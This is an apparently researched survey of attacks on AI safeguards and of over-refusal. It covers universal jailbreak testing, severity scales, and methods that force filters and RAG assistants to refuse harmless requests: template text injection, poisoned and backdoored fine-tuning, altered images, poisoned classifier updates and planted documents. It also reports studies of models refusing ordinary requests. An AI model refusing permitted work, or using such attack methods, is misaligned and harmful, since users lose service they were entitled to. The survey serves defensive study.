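The cost figures for Grok and Gemini are averages. For Claude and GPT, in which testing found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI's technical paper *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a statistical lower bound of $14,200 on the cost of finding one, if one exists. The actual cost could be much higher for either model, so the test can't show which is more resistant.

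On Grok, about 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with about 77% of the expert-guided ones. A tester who ran only the random search would have concluded that most attacks on Grok fail.

FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. The techniques were public, so developers could have trained their safeguards against them, and a score of zero doesn't show how a model would fare against a new attack. WIRED quotes Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who objects that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. His point about the limits of a count is fair, but each of the 249 successes on Gemini covered most of the requests in a dangerous domain, and two competitors had blocked the same attacks.

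### Why one method for many tasks matters more

FAR.AI and Anthropic both focus on universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues explain this focus with the example of a person without expertise who wants to make a weapon. That person can't tell whether an answer is correct and needs detailed help with each of many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question leaves them without help on most of the steps.

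Suppose a project has ten steps and an attacker needs a detailed answer for each. If the attack method works 95% of the time, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it works 60% of the time, the chance is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues built a similar model using the results of their best tester, who got detailed answers to 60% of the questions and partial information on the others. They estimate that the classifiers could make success several orders of magnitude less likely for processes with many steps. They present the model as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

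One objection is that attackers can combine several narrow methods. Sharma and colleagues checked this by pooling each tester's reports, and the best tester got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. They did not pool reports across testers, though, as attackers who share their methods could.

Papers also differ on how many queries a jailbreak must work on to count as "universal". Sharma and colleagues say the "vast majority", and FAR.AI requires more than three quarters. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a majority in a footnote, but their headline result requires all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability in their production system worked on at least six of the eight, which makes "no universal jailbreak" doubtful under the footnote's definition, although it is true under the headline test.

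The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks had political consequences for Fable 5. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards to Limit Offensive AI* (Bansal) reports that an outside bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak before launch. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, US officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", but the government's response led to the model's suspension until 1 July. Both accounts could be true, because a narrow method can still obtain dangerous information.

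### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating individual cyber jailbreaks, so that developers and governments could discuss them in the same terms. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level.

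| Axis | What the assessor asks | What raises or lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score. |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. |
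| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack? | The score rises as the model does more of the work. |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, can score 0. |

Capability gain is scored first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

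This rule corrects a fault in success rates, which count a bypass as a success even if the attacker could have found the answer with a search engine. It matters especially for Fable 5, whose safety margin blocks many requests that Anthropic considers low-risk or benign, because bypassing the block on one of those requests gives an attacker almost nothing.

But the rule's result depends on which tasks the assessor has tried. A researcher may demonstrate a technique on an old flaw because doing so is safe. If the same technique would also get the model to search for unknown flaws, a score based on the demonstration would be far too low, and the breadth axis could not correct it because scoring would already have stopped. An assessor should therefore try the technique on harder tasks before accepting a zero.

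For other jailbreaks, assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might do so when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in common software or when the developer has no quick fix. Assessors can therefore treat some narrow jailbreaks as emergencies, even though a count of universal jailbreaks wouldn't include them.

In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 30% of the score depends on whether a technique carries over to other subjects and 40% on how many companies and models it affects. The formula doesn't account for what attackers could already do, so a widely applicable technique can score well even if its output is useless to them.

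The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, then proposed a common standard in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes four components much like Anthropic's, each scored from 0 to 3. The capability gain score sets both upper and lower limits on the final rating, whereas Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a level at their discretion. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

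A common scale still leaves open who applies it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors write that developers listen to reports but contest their severity and decide alone when to update safeguards. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer can dispute the entire score by disputing the capability gain.

Neither Anthropic's scale nor the Forum's covers forced refusals. A passage that makes an assistant refuse every request about a company's products would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale because it unblocks no capability.

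## How can an attacker make a filter block harmless requests?

An attacker can make a filter block someone else's harmless requests by changing the text the filter receives or by changing the filter itself. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang et al., released October 2024, revised April 2025) tests both approaches.

In their scenario, a user's software joins each message to a prompt template, a block of standing text saved in a configuration file, and sends the result to the service. The service screens the whole request. Let f be the safeguard, which returns 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". An attack on the message u with the template t succeeds when

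f(u + t) = 0 and f′(u + g(t)) = 1

where + joins two pieces of text, g(t) is the template after the attacker has changed it, and f′ is the safeguard after the attacker has tampered with it. The first condition excludes ordinary over-refusal. Since the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, the aim is to make both conditions hold for every harmless message.

### What access the attacker needs

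Zhang and colleagues consider four kinds of attacker.

| Attack | What the attacker can change | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| White-box prompt injection | The victim's prompt template | A copy of the safeguard, including its parameters |
| Black-box prompt injection | The victim's prompt template | The ability to send queries to the safeguard and read the replies |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | The data used to train the model further | Nothing on the victim's device |
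| Poisoned fine-tuning with a backdoor | The training data and the victim's template | A trigger phrase to put in both |

A flaw in the user's software might let an attacker overwrite the template, or the user might copy a tampered template from an online article. An attacker could also take over one component of an agent system and use it to feed text to the model. The paper suggests that the fine-tuning attacks could come from an insider at the developer or from a poisoned dataset offered for download.

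### How many harmless requests the safeguards blocked

The researchers collected harmless prompts, including short general questions, programming tasks, maths problems, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. They used some to develop the added text and kept the rest for testing. They targeted the first three versions of Llama Guard, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and an open model called Vicuna. Llama Guard is a guardrail classifier, but the other three models are assistants, so a "block" from them is a trained refusal.

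The table gives the share of harmless test requests that each safeguard blocked when the added text had to work on every kind of task. Each figure is an average over 20 repetitions.

| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random place |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | White-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
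| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | White-box | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

When the researchers restricted the added text to English words, about 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of requests. When they also banned a list of toxic words, the text grew to about 49 characters and the filter blocked 97.6%. An attacker therefore doesn't need openly alarming words. The text can still look odd, because the researchers favoured short wording that didn't resemble a harmful request over wording that reads naturally.

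The position of the attack text matters, and it depends on how much of the request the attacker controls. Someone who edits a template can put the text at the end of every request, but someone who controls only a passage in a longer document usually can't. The attacks also worked better when the user's message was a short question than when it was a long programming or logic problem.

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack. The difference was small when the attack text came at the end of the request, but when it was inserted at a random place, the success rate rose from 53.5% on the first version to 83.5% on the third. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have neglected false positives, but they did not test what caused the change.

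An attacker who can't inspect a safeguard might develop text against a public one and reuse it. Text made for Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2, which is built on the same family of models, to block 65.8% of requests. The rate was 54.8% on Vicuna, 27.8% on the first Llama Guard and only 0.7% on GPT-4o.

GPT-4o was also the most resistant model when the researchers attacked it directly. A user whose assistant refuses 15.5% of requests can still get most work done. Refusals would disrupt an agent more, because its software may add the same template at every step. If each step independently had a 15.5% chance of a refusal, the agent would finish ten steps without a refusal only about 19% of the time.

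### Poisoned fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In the simpler of the two fine-tuning attacks, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 on ten harmless questions, each paired with a refusal. The model then refused 57.4% of harmless test requests. GPT-4o refused 2.3% after the same training.

The backdoor version used 20 examples, which paired questions containing a trigger phrase with refusals and other questions with normal answers. When the phrase appeared in a request, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of the time and GPT-4o refused 12.5% of the time. The phrase was an ordinary, polite instruction that would be unlikely to look suspicious in a template.

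The paper's introduction describes a GPT-3.5 model that "universally" denies 78% of requests. That is an overstatement, because the figure applies only to requests that contain the phrase. To insert the phrase into requests, the attacker needs access to the victim's template as well as the training data, unless users happen to write the phrase anyway. The figure for an attacker who controls only the training data is 57.4%.

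### Two defences and their cost

Zhang and colleagues tested two jailbreak defences designed by other researchers. One makes random changes to the request, on the theory that attack text stops working when a few characters change. The other adds protective text optimised to counteract the attacker's text.

Both defenses reduced the success rate of the white-box attack to "at least 40%", according to the paper, which presumably means that it never fell below that level. But they also made the safeguards less accurate when no attack was under way, with the true-positive rate falling below 30% and the false-positive rate rising above 10%.

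At those rates, the hypothetical service in the first section, which receives 1,000 harmful requests in a million, would miss more than 700 of them and wrongly block about 100,000 harmless requests. The undefended classifier in that example missed 50 and wrongly blocked 9,990. An operator who installed either defence would therefore cause many of the false blocks that an attacker wants, and would also let most harmful requests through.

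The paper also recommends two measures that take less effort. Users should protect their software against intrusion and phishing, and when many requests fail, someone should inspect everything the software sends.

### What the 97% figure leaves out

In the template attacks, the attacker has already broken into the victim's configuration or persuaded the victim to install a tampered template. Someone with that much control might gain more from other attacks, such as redirecting the user's messages to another server. Zhang and colleagues answer that a forced refusal is harder to notice than a crash. This is plausible, but the attack ends as soon as someone reads the template and deletes the added text.

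The researchers illustrate the danger with AnythingLLM, a framework for building applications on language models. A public database listed 46 vulnerabilities in it, most involving improper access to files. When the template contained the added text, an application that used Llama Guard 3 to screen maths questions failed on almost all of them. The example assumes the text is already in place. An attacker would still have to exploit a vulnerability or deceive the user to put it there.

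The success rates therefore measure how a filter behaves after a break-in, not how likely an outsider is to get a user's requests blocked. For attackers with less access, the important result is that a few dozen characters can make a filter block an otherwise harmless request. Such an attacker could try to insert those characters another way, such as by planting them in a document that the assistant will retrieve.

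### Altered pictures

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that doesn't require control of the victim's template. The attacker slightly alters pictures of everyday scenes and posts them online. A user downloads one and uploads it to an image-editing or question-answering service with their own request. The service's guard model, which checks pictures and text together, then blocks the request.

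The researchers altered 100 pictures from each of two public collections and tested them on four guard models, including a version of Llama Guard 3 that accepts images. For each picture, they generated ten realistic requests that they had not used to make the alterations, and replaced any request that a guard blocked when it was paired with the original picture. With the original pictures, the guards blocked at most 0.4% of requests. With the more strongly altered pictures from one collection, each guard blocked between 75.6% and 85.9%.

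An attacker could also choose which violation the filter reports. Llama Guard labelled harmless pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time when the researchers targeted that category, and as sex-related crime 79.8% of the time when they targeted that one. On a service that suspends accounts after serious violations, such a label could get the user suspended as well as blocking the request.

Routine image processing gave little protection. Against Llama Guard, the attack with smaller alterations succeeded 78.4% of the time. JPEG compression reduced this to 71.2%, blurring to 67.0% and smoothing to 61.4%.

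However, the attacker needed the parameters of the exact guard in use. Pictures made for one guard worked on the others between 0.7% and 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues consider this an advantage for a company attacking a rival, because its own guard would be unaffected. But it also lets a service avoid this version of the attack by using a guard with secret parameters. Secrecy can fail, as when researchers extracted Apple's NeuralHash from a Mac, but a guard that runs only on the provider's servers is harder to copy.

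### Poisoned updates to a newer guardrail

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, attacked Llama Guard 4 by poisoning its training data. Their attacker has no direct access to the data, unlike the one in Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, and instead exploits Rapid Response, a method developers use to keep classifiers up to date. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer has a language model write variations of it and retrains the classifier to block them. According to Huang and colleagues, Anthropic has adopted this method for some of its safeguards.

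The attacker submits working jailbreaks that also contain instructions for the model that writes the variations. If that model follows the instructions, it writes harmless requests of the attacker's choosing, and the developer's system adds them to the training data as examples of unsafe content. The attack on the spam filter SpamBayes worked similarly.

In the experiments, the classifier trained on 6,000 examples, half of them variations of jailbreaks and half real harmless conversations. The attackers needed about 18 poisoned submissions to control 1% of the examples. With that share, they could choose which harmless requests the classifier would block:

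- **By format.** The classifier blocked 100% of exam questions in the targeted format, whether that was multiple choice or a data format such as JSON. For plain text it blocked 90.5%.
- **By subject.** It blocked 98% of questions on professional law when the attackers targeted that subject, but only 47% of those on school biology. The average over five targeted subjects was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% for other subjects.
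- **By name.** It blocked 98% of requests that mentioned ChatGPT when the attackers targeted that name, and 19% of similar requests that mentioned Claude.

Without poisoning, the false-positive rates for the exam questions were close to zero. A developer would find it hard to notice such a narrow attack, because it would barely change the average false-positive rate across all traffic. The paper's figures for harmless requests in general are less consistent. Its introduction gives a false-positive rate of up to 88% with 1% of the data poisoned, while a later chart gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned.

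The researchers stopped the attack on professional law by replacing the model that wrote the variations with Meta SecAlign, which is trained to ignore instructions planted in its input. The false-positive rate on legal questions fell from 98% to 0%. However, the researchers tested only fixed, handwritten instructions, and they warn that an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

They also tried screening submissions with another language model, which missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would have to send about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 through, which is more work but may still be practical if the attacker automates it.

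The main uncertainty is how closely the experiment resembles a real company's process. Huang and colleagues built their own version of Rapid Response with Google's Gemini models, and a developer may have other checks on what enters the training data. Neither they nor Shi and colleagues repeated the template attack on a newer text guardrail, but both studies show that the broader problem of forced false blocks persisted after the models of 2024.

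### Did reasoning protect GPT-4o?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted their attacks because it reasons through a request, which makes meaningless added text less likely to mislead it. They did not test this hypothesis.

GPT-4o is a poor example of the effect because it replies without first writing out a chain of reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that such a chat model has no opportunity to deliberate, so the choice between refusing and complying happens at the boundary between the user's prompt and the reply. The same study found that in models that do reason first, the written reasoning affects whether they refuse. Reasoning could therefore help a model disregard irrelevant text, but it could also lead the model to refuse.

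The picture attack offers some evidence on whether reasoning helps a guard resist. One of the four guards, ShieldVLM, reasons about the picture and the text before it gives a verdict. Altered pictures still made it block 70% to 77% of harmless requests across the tests, compared with 74% to 86% for the other three. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped little, if at all, but the guards also differ in their training and in how they process images, and the attackers had ShieldVLM's parameters but not GPT-4o's.

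GPT-4o's resistance has other possible explanations. Black-box access alone can't explain it, since the same kind of attack made Llama Guard 3 block up to 86.6% of requests. But Llama Guard only has to output "safe" or "unsafe", while GPT-4o normally answers a question and has to abandon that answer to refuse. GPT-4o may also have had better safety training than GPT-3.5. A proper test would run the same attack on one model with its reasoning on and then off.

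### Why harmless wording can cause a refusal

Even models trained on correctly labelled examples reject some harmless requests, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing remedies do little to explain why. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose that models learn to associate refusing with the harmless parts of harmful requests, which they call refusal triggers. Most of the wording in a harmful request is ordinary, but the refusal paired with it in safety training applies to the whole request. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of creating a video, so the model learns to associate both with refusing.

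To test the idea, they took the harmful requests from a training set and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each. They then rewrote the harmless remainders to resemble the original requests less and less. If the explanation is right, a model should most often refuse the versions closest to the originals.

The researchers trained their models to minimise

loss = α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with answers)

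where the loss measures how far the model is from the desired reply, and α sets the weight given to refusals. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 with little safety training refused the harmless requests before and after this training.

| Harmless test requests | Before | After, α = 0.2 | After, α = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful part removed, the rest kept | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
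| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Free to drop several details | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The last column (α = 1) is weak evidence because the model trained only on refusals and may have learned to refuse nearly everything. The α = 0.2 column is more informative because the model also trained on harmless questions with normal answers. It refused less often as the requests moved away from the harmful originals, as the explanation predicts. However, dropping details also makes a request vaguer, which could itself affect refusals.

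To reduce these refusals, Xue and colleagues then trained the model to answer 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, in place of about 22,000 general ones. Refusals of school maths problems fell from 95.75% to 0.99%, and refusals of general questions fell from 57.2% to 21.1%. However, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The original training was crude, since it led the model to refuse nearly 96% of school maths problems, so these figures are not reliable estimates for commercial assistants. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is a rough measure.

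A single word can have a similar effect. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added unrelated words to prompts for eight small and medium-sized open models. They ranked a large vocabulary by how strongly each word pushed one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, towards refusal. Then they added the ten top-ranked words, one at a time, to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

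In another test, the researchers added a word to the end of harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B often answered. For 267 of the 321 prompts, the model could reliably name the out-of-place word when asked in a separate chat, but its refusal rate on those prompts still rose by 33 percentage points. The ranking of words also varied between models, which may help explain why text made for one safeguard often fails on another.

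Guardrails and other defences learn associations similar to those these two studies found in trained refusals. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection react to the position of text, particular words and whole topics, whether or not anyone intends harm. Separate guard models had the same problem when their training data consisted largely of attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model trained to resist injection refused about 70% of 61 harmless samples that contained words common in attacks. One refused sample was documentation on ignoring blank spaces when comparing two versions of a file.

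Huang and colleagues' poisoning experiment on Llama Guard 4 is direct evidence that a guardrail classifier can learn to associate a harmless feature with harm. They deliberately made a feature such as a product's name appear mainly in training examples labelled unsafe, and the classifier began to block harmless requests that had it. Ordinary safety training can create the same kind of association by accident when a harmless word or format is more common in the harmful examples than in the harmless ones. An attacker who finds such an association in a finished classifier can exploit it without touching the training data.

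Developers can weaken these associations by adding harmless examples that contain the same wording, as Xue and colleagues did, but they have to know which wording to include. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a test set for injection detectors that places known trigger words in harmless text, and whose creators warn that it may underestimate false blocks on more varied, realistic prompts. An attacker can search for associations with wording that developers have not included.

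## Can a planted document make an assistant refuse an innocent question?

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A service converts every document in a collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, then gives the assistant the question and the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The collection may hold company records, customer reviews or pages from the open web.

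If outsiders can add to the collection, one of them can plant a blocking document, which makes the assistant decline to answer a harmless question. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) suggest that a business owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or someone with a criminal record might do it to suppress answers that mention the record. Users can't check a refusal against other sources as they can a false answer. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) classes these as availability attacks, separate from the better-known kind in which a planted document makes an assistant give a false answer.

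A blocking document works only if the service retrieves it for the question and the assistant then declines. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, write the two conditions as

d ∈ R(q, K ∪ {d}; k) and G(q, D) ∈ refusals

where q is the question, K the original collection and d the planted document. R returns the k documents that best match the question, D is that set with d in it, and G is the assistant's reply.

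These attacks mostly target the assistant's own trained tendency to refuse, which some of the studies call a "guardrail", rather than a separate classifier. Commercial models may also have a filter. When Shafran and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro where *Sex and the City* takes place, its filter for sexually explicit content blocked the question even though there was no attack.

The attacker has much less control here than in the previous section's template attacks. In most of these experiments, the assistant received five documents, and the attacker had written one of them. The attacker couldn't remove the other four, which might contain the correct answer.

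### From gibberish to apparent risk

Shafran and colleagues called their attack jamming. They used software to tune each document by repeatedly querying the target system. On six small and medium-sized open models, with 100 questions from each of two public collections, the documents blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had answered before. The system retrieved the planted document more than 97% of the time for the intended question and never for a different one, so a jamming document suppresses one answer and leaves the others unaffected.

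The tuned text was mostly gibberish, which made it easy to detect. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, averaged 291 for the jamming documents and 16 for clean ones.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler attack, MutedRAG. The attacker plants documents containing an openly harmful request, and the assistant refuses that request instead of answering the user's question. The attacker doesn't need to query the target. Across eight models, the attack blocked 65% to 97% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4 refused 79% of the HotpotQA questions, but only about 25% in each of the other two sets. Suo and colleagues think stronger models focus more on the user's question and less on the planted text.

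They also claim that one document can block several questions, but their figures support this for only one of the three question sets, HotpotQA. Before any further tuning, 785 documents reached 3,724 HotpotQA questions. On Natural Questions, a set answerable from Wikipedia, 1,468 documents reached 1,452 questions, or about one each.

*SafeRAG* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on RAG systems, includes a "white DoS" (denial-of-service) attack. According to Li and colleagues, its documents are disguised as safety warnings, which state that the retrieved material is distorted and tell the assistant to refuse. The benchmark is small, with 100 test pairs, all in Chinese and built from news text, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field.

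MutedRAG and the SafeRAG warnings both rely on instructions, which newer models are better at ignoring and which injection filters look for. Li and colleagues designed TabooRAG to work without instructions. A TabooRAG document makes an ordinary question look risky to answer, for instance because of physical harm, social bias or a legal problem, and the assistant's safety training then leads it to refuse.

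### TabooRAG's results

In TabooRAG, a language model writes one document per question. The attackers test the document on their own stand-in system, which uses a different retriever from the target's, and then plant it without querying the target. This takes about nine language model calls per document, compared with about 3,900 for Jamming.

Li and colleagues tested nine models on 600 questions, 200 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which is based on web searches. GPT-5.2 classed 508 of the questions as far from anything sensitive, and many of the others were health questions from MS MARCO.

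The table shows how often each attack stopped GPT-5.2 from answering. The second figure in each cell is the rate when Prompt-Guard, a small Meta classifier that detects injected instructions, screened new documents before they entered the collection.

| Attack | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jamming | 21.5% / 5.0% | 19.5% / 4.6% | 25.2% / 6.5% |
| MutedRAG | 5.6% / 0.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 4.6% / 3.1% |
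| SafeRAG warnings | 25.0% / 0.0% | 8.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 76.3% / 73.1% | 68.5% / 67.8% | 94.5% / 76.0% |

On Natural Questions, MutedRAG still blocked 74.8% of questions on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, but only 5.6% on the newer GPT-5.2. The service retrieved MutedRAG's document for 94.4% of those questions, but GPT-5.2 answered most of them anyway.

With TabooRAG, by contrast, getting the document retrieved is harder than getting GPT-5.2 to decline. On Natural Questions, the service retrieved the document for 82.4% of questions, and GPT-5.2 declined to answer about 93% of those. On MS MARCO, the corresponding figures were 70.6% and about 97%.

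Better retrieval doesn't reliably help the defender. When Li and colleagues added keyword search to the retriever, TabooRAG's success rate on MS MARCO rose from 68.5% to 86.9%, because the service found the planted document more often. Adding a model that re-ranked the results lowered the success rate to 54.9% in one version and 64.7% in another.

Across all nine models and three question sets, TabooRAG averaged 62.1% after the injection filter, while the best rival in each setting averaged 37.1%. That rival was always one of two attacks that other researchers had built to plant false answers and that Li and colleagues adapted to cause refusals. Without the filter, TabooRAG led in 17 of the 27 settings, and the SafeRAG warnings beat it on HotpotQA for eight of the nine models. TabooRAG's advantage therefore depends partly on the filter, which detects the kind of content that TabooRAG leaves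 out.

All these rates are for attackers who have already placed a document in the collection and know the question in advance. Real systems may also process documents differently. *Confundo* (2026) points out that working RAG systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, and that existing poisoning attacks work only when the document isn't split, for example because it is short. A long blocking document might lose its effect when split, but an attacker can write a short one.

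### What counted as a refusal

Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the assistant answered a question without the planted document but failed to answer it with the document present. Failures included abstentions as well as safety refusals. The service's standing instructions told the assistant to say "I don't know" if the documents held no answer, and Li and colleagues, like Shafran and colleagues before them, counted that reply as a success for the attack.

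An assistant might reply "I don't know" because the planted document confused it, which would weaken the claim that safety training causes the failures. To check, Li and colleagues reran 212 cases that had produced this reply, removing only the instruction to use those words. The assistant then refused explicitly in 206 of them (97.2%). The test is imperfect because removing the instruction also took away the approved way to say that information was missing.

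In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers also gave the assistant every document known to contain the correct answer, so that it couldn't lack the information. GPT-5.2 still declined to answer 77.8% of the Natural Questions items.

An abstention is also harder to notice than a refusal. A user who reads "I don't know" will probably conclude that the collection has no answer, and an operator who monitors safety refusals won't see the abstention.

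The success rates rightly exclude questions that the assistant failed to answer even without an attack. Including them would have raised TabooRAG's rates on GPT-5.2 to 87.0%, 76.5% and 98.5%. But the published percentages imply that the exclusions shrink the three samples from 200 questions each to about 108, 153 and 65. The 94.5% for HotpotQA is the least certain, since one question changes it by about 1.5 percentage points.

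Errors in judging the replies are a smaller concern. GPT-5.2 labelled each reply as an answer or a refusal, and people then checked 17,300 of the labels. It had mislabelled 0.8% of the answers and 0.4% of the refusals.

### Why the documents worked on other models

Earlier forced-refusal attacks worked poorly on models they weren't designed for. Jamming documents tuned on one open model blocked answers to at most 19% of questions on another, and at most 13% on eight larger or commercial models. Text that Zhang and colleagues made for Llama Guard 3 had almost no effect on GPT-4o.

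TabooRAG documents transferred far better. On the Natural Questions dataset, documents tuned on Llama-3-8B made GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3% of questions. The rate was at least 42% for every pairing of nine stand-in models with nine targets. An attacker can therefore prepare documents on a small free model and use them against a commercial one.

GPT-5.2 also wrote the documents in this test, though. When the open model Qwen3-32B wrote them instead, documents tuned on Llama-3-8B had a 62.0% blocking rate on GPT-5.2. In the main set-up, which used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the stand-in, the same change lowered GPT-5.2's rate on Natural Questions from 76.3% to 60.2%, while the average over the other eight models fell only from about 67% to 66%. GPT-5.2 may be especially susceptible to its own writing, but this is only a guess, because DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell by a similar amount. Even the lower figures are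 well above anything jamming achieved on a model it wasn't tuned on.

Li and colleagues attribute the attack's transfer between models to what they call alignment homogeneity. Developers train their models to refuse in similar situations, so a context that one model treats as risky tends to be treated the same way by others. Apparent risk depends on the meaning of the text, which models process in much the same way, whereas gibberish tuned on one model exploits a quirk of that model.

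To test the idea, the researchers checked whether the same documents succeeded on different models. They did, more often than the models' separate success rates would predict. Agreement between pairs of models averaged about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the models still disagreed often. The overlap also extended across developers. If one document blocked a given model and another did not, the results on models from other families would identify the successful document about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

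The models' shared pattern also appeared in an analysis of 330 cases in which the service had retrieved the document, so failed retrievals, which would lead all the models to answer, don't account for it. Nor do certain words that trigger refusals in every model, because a predictor that used only the wording of the question and document did no better than guessing for a given model and question set.

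A third possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that some planted documents may be more believable than others, or some questions may have weaker correct evidence among the retrieved documents. Either would make several models refuse the same questions even if they shared no refusal criteria. Li and colleagues have some evidence against this from five open models, where TabooRAG documents shifted internal activations towards a pattern associated with refusal. Documents from the other attacks had much less of this effect on the newer models. This supports the view that safety training is involved, but a more direct test would give the same documents to two versions of a model, only one of them trained to refuse.

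### The defences and what they left standing

Li and colleagues tried six defences, one at a time, against TabooRAG with GPT-5.2 as the target. The table shows the share of questions that the attack still blocked.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Remove retrieved passages that look like injections | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
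| Remove retrieved passages with little relevance to the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Re-check each refusal against the documents | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Screen uploads for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screen uploads with a fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

The best single result came from rewording the questions on MS MARCO, which still left 43.8% of them blocked. Rewording did almost nothing on the other two datasets. Shafran and colleagues had found it much more effective against jamming, with the attack succeeding at most 16% of the time. Their jamming documents depended on the exact wording of the question, while TabooRAG's documents match its meaning.

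Perplexity checks give similar results. They catch jamming and MutedRAG documents, but TabooRAG documents read like ordinary prose, and their perplexity scores overlap with those of clean text.

Removing suspicious passages after retrieval sometimes made the attack more successful. The injection filter raised the attack's success rate on MS MARCO from 68.5% to 71.2%, probably because it discarded some harmless passages and kept the planted one, which left the assistant with less material for an answer. The relevance filter can't separate blocking documents from harmless ones, because a blocking document has to be relevant to the question to be retrieved.

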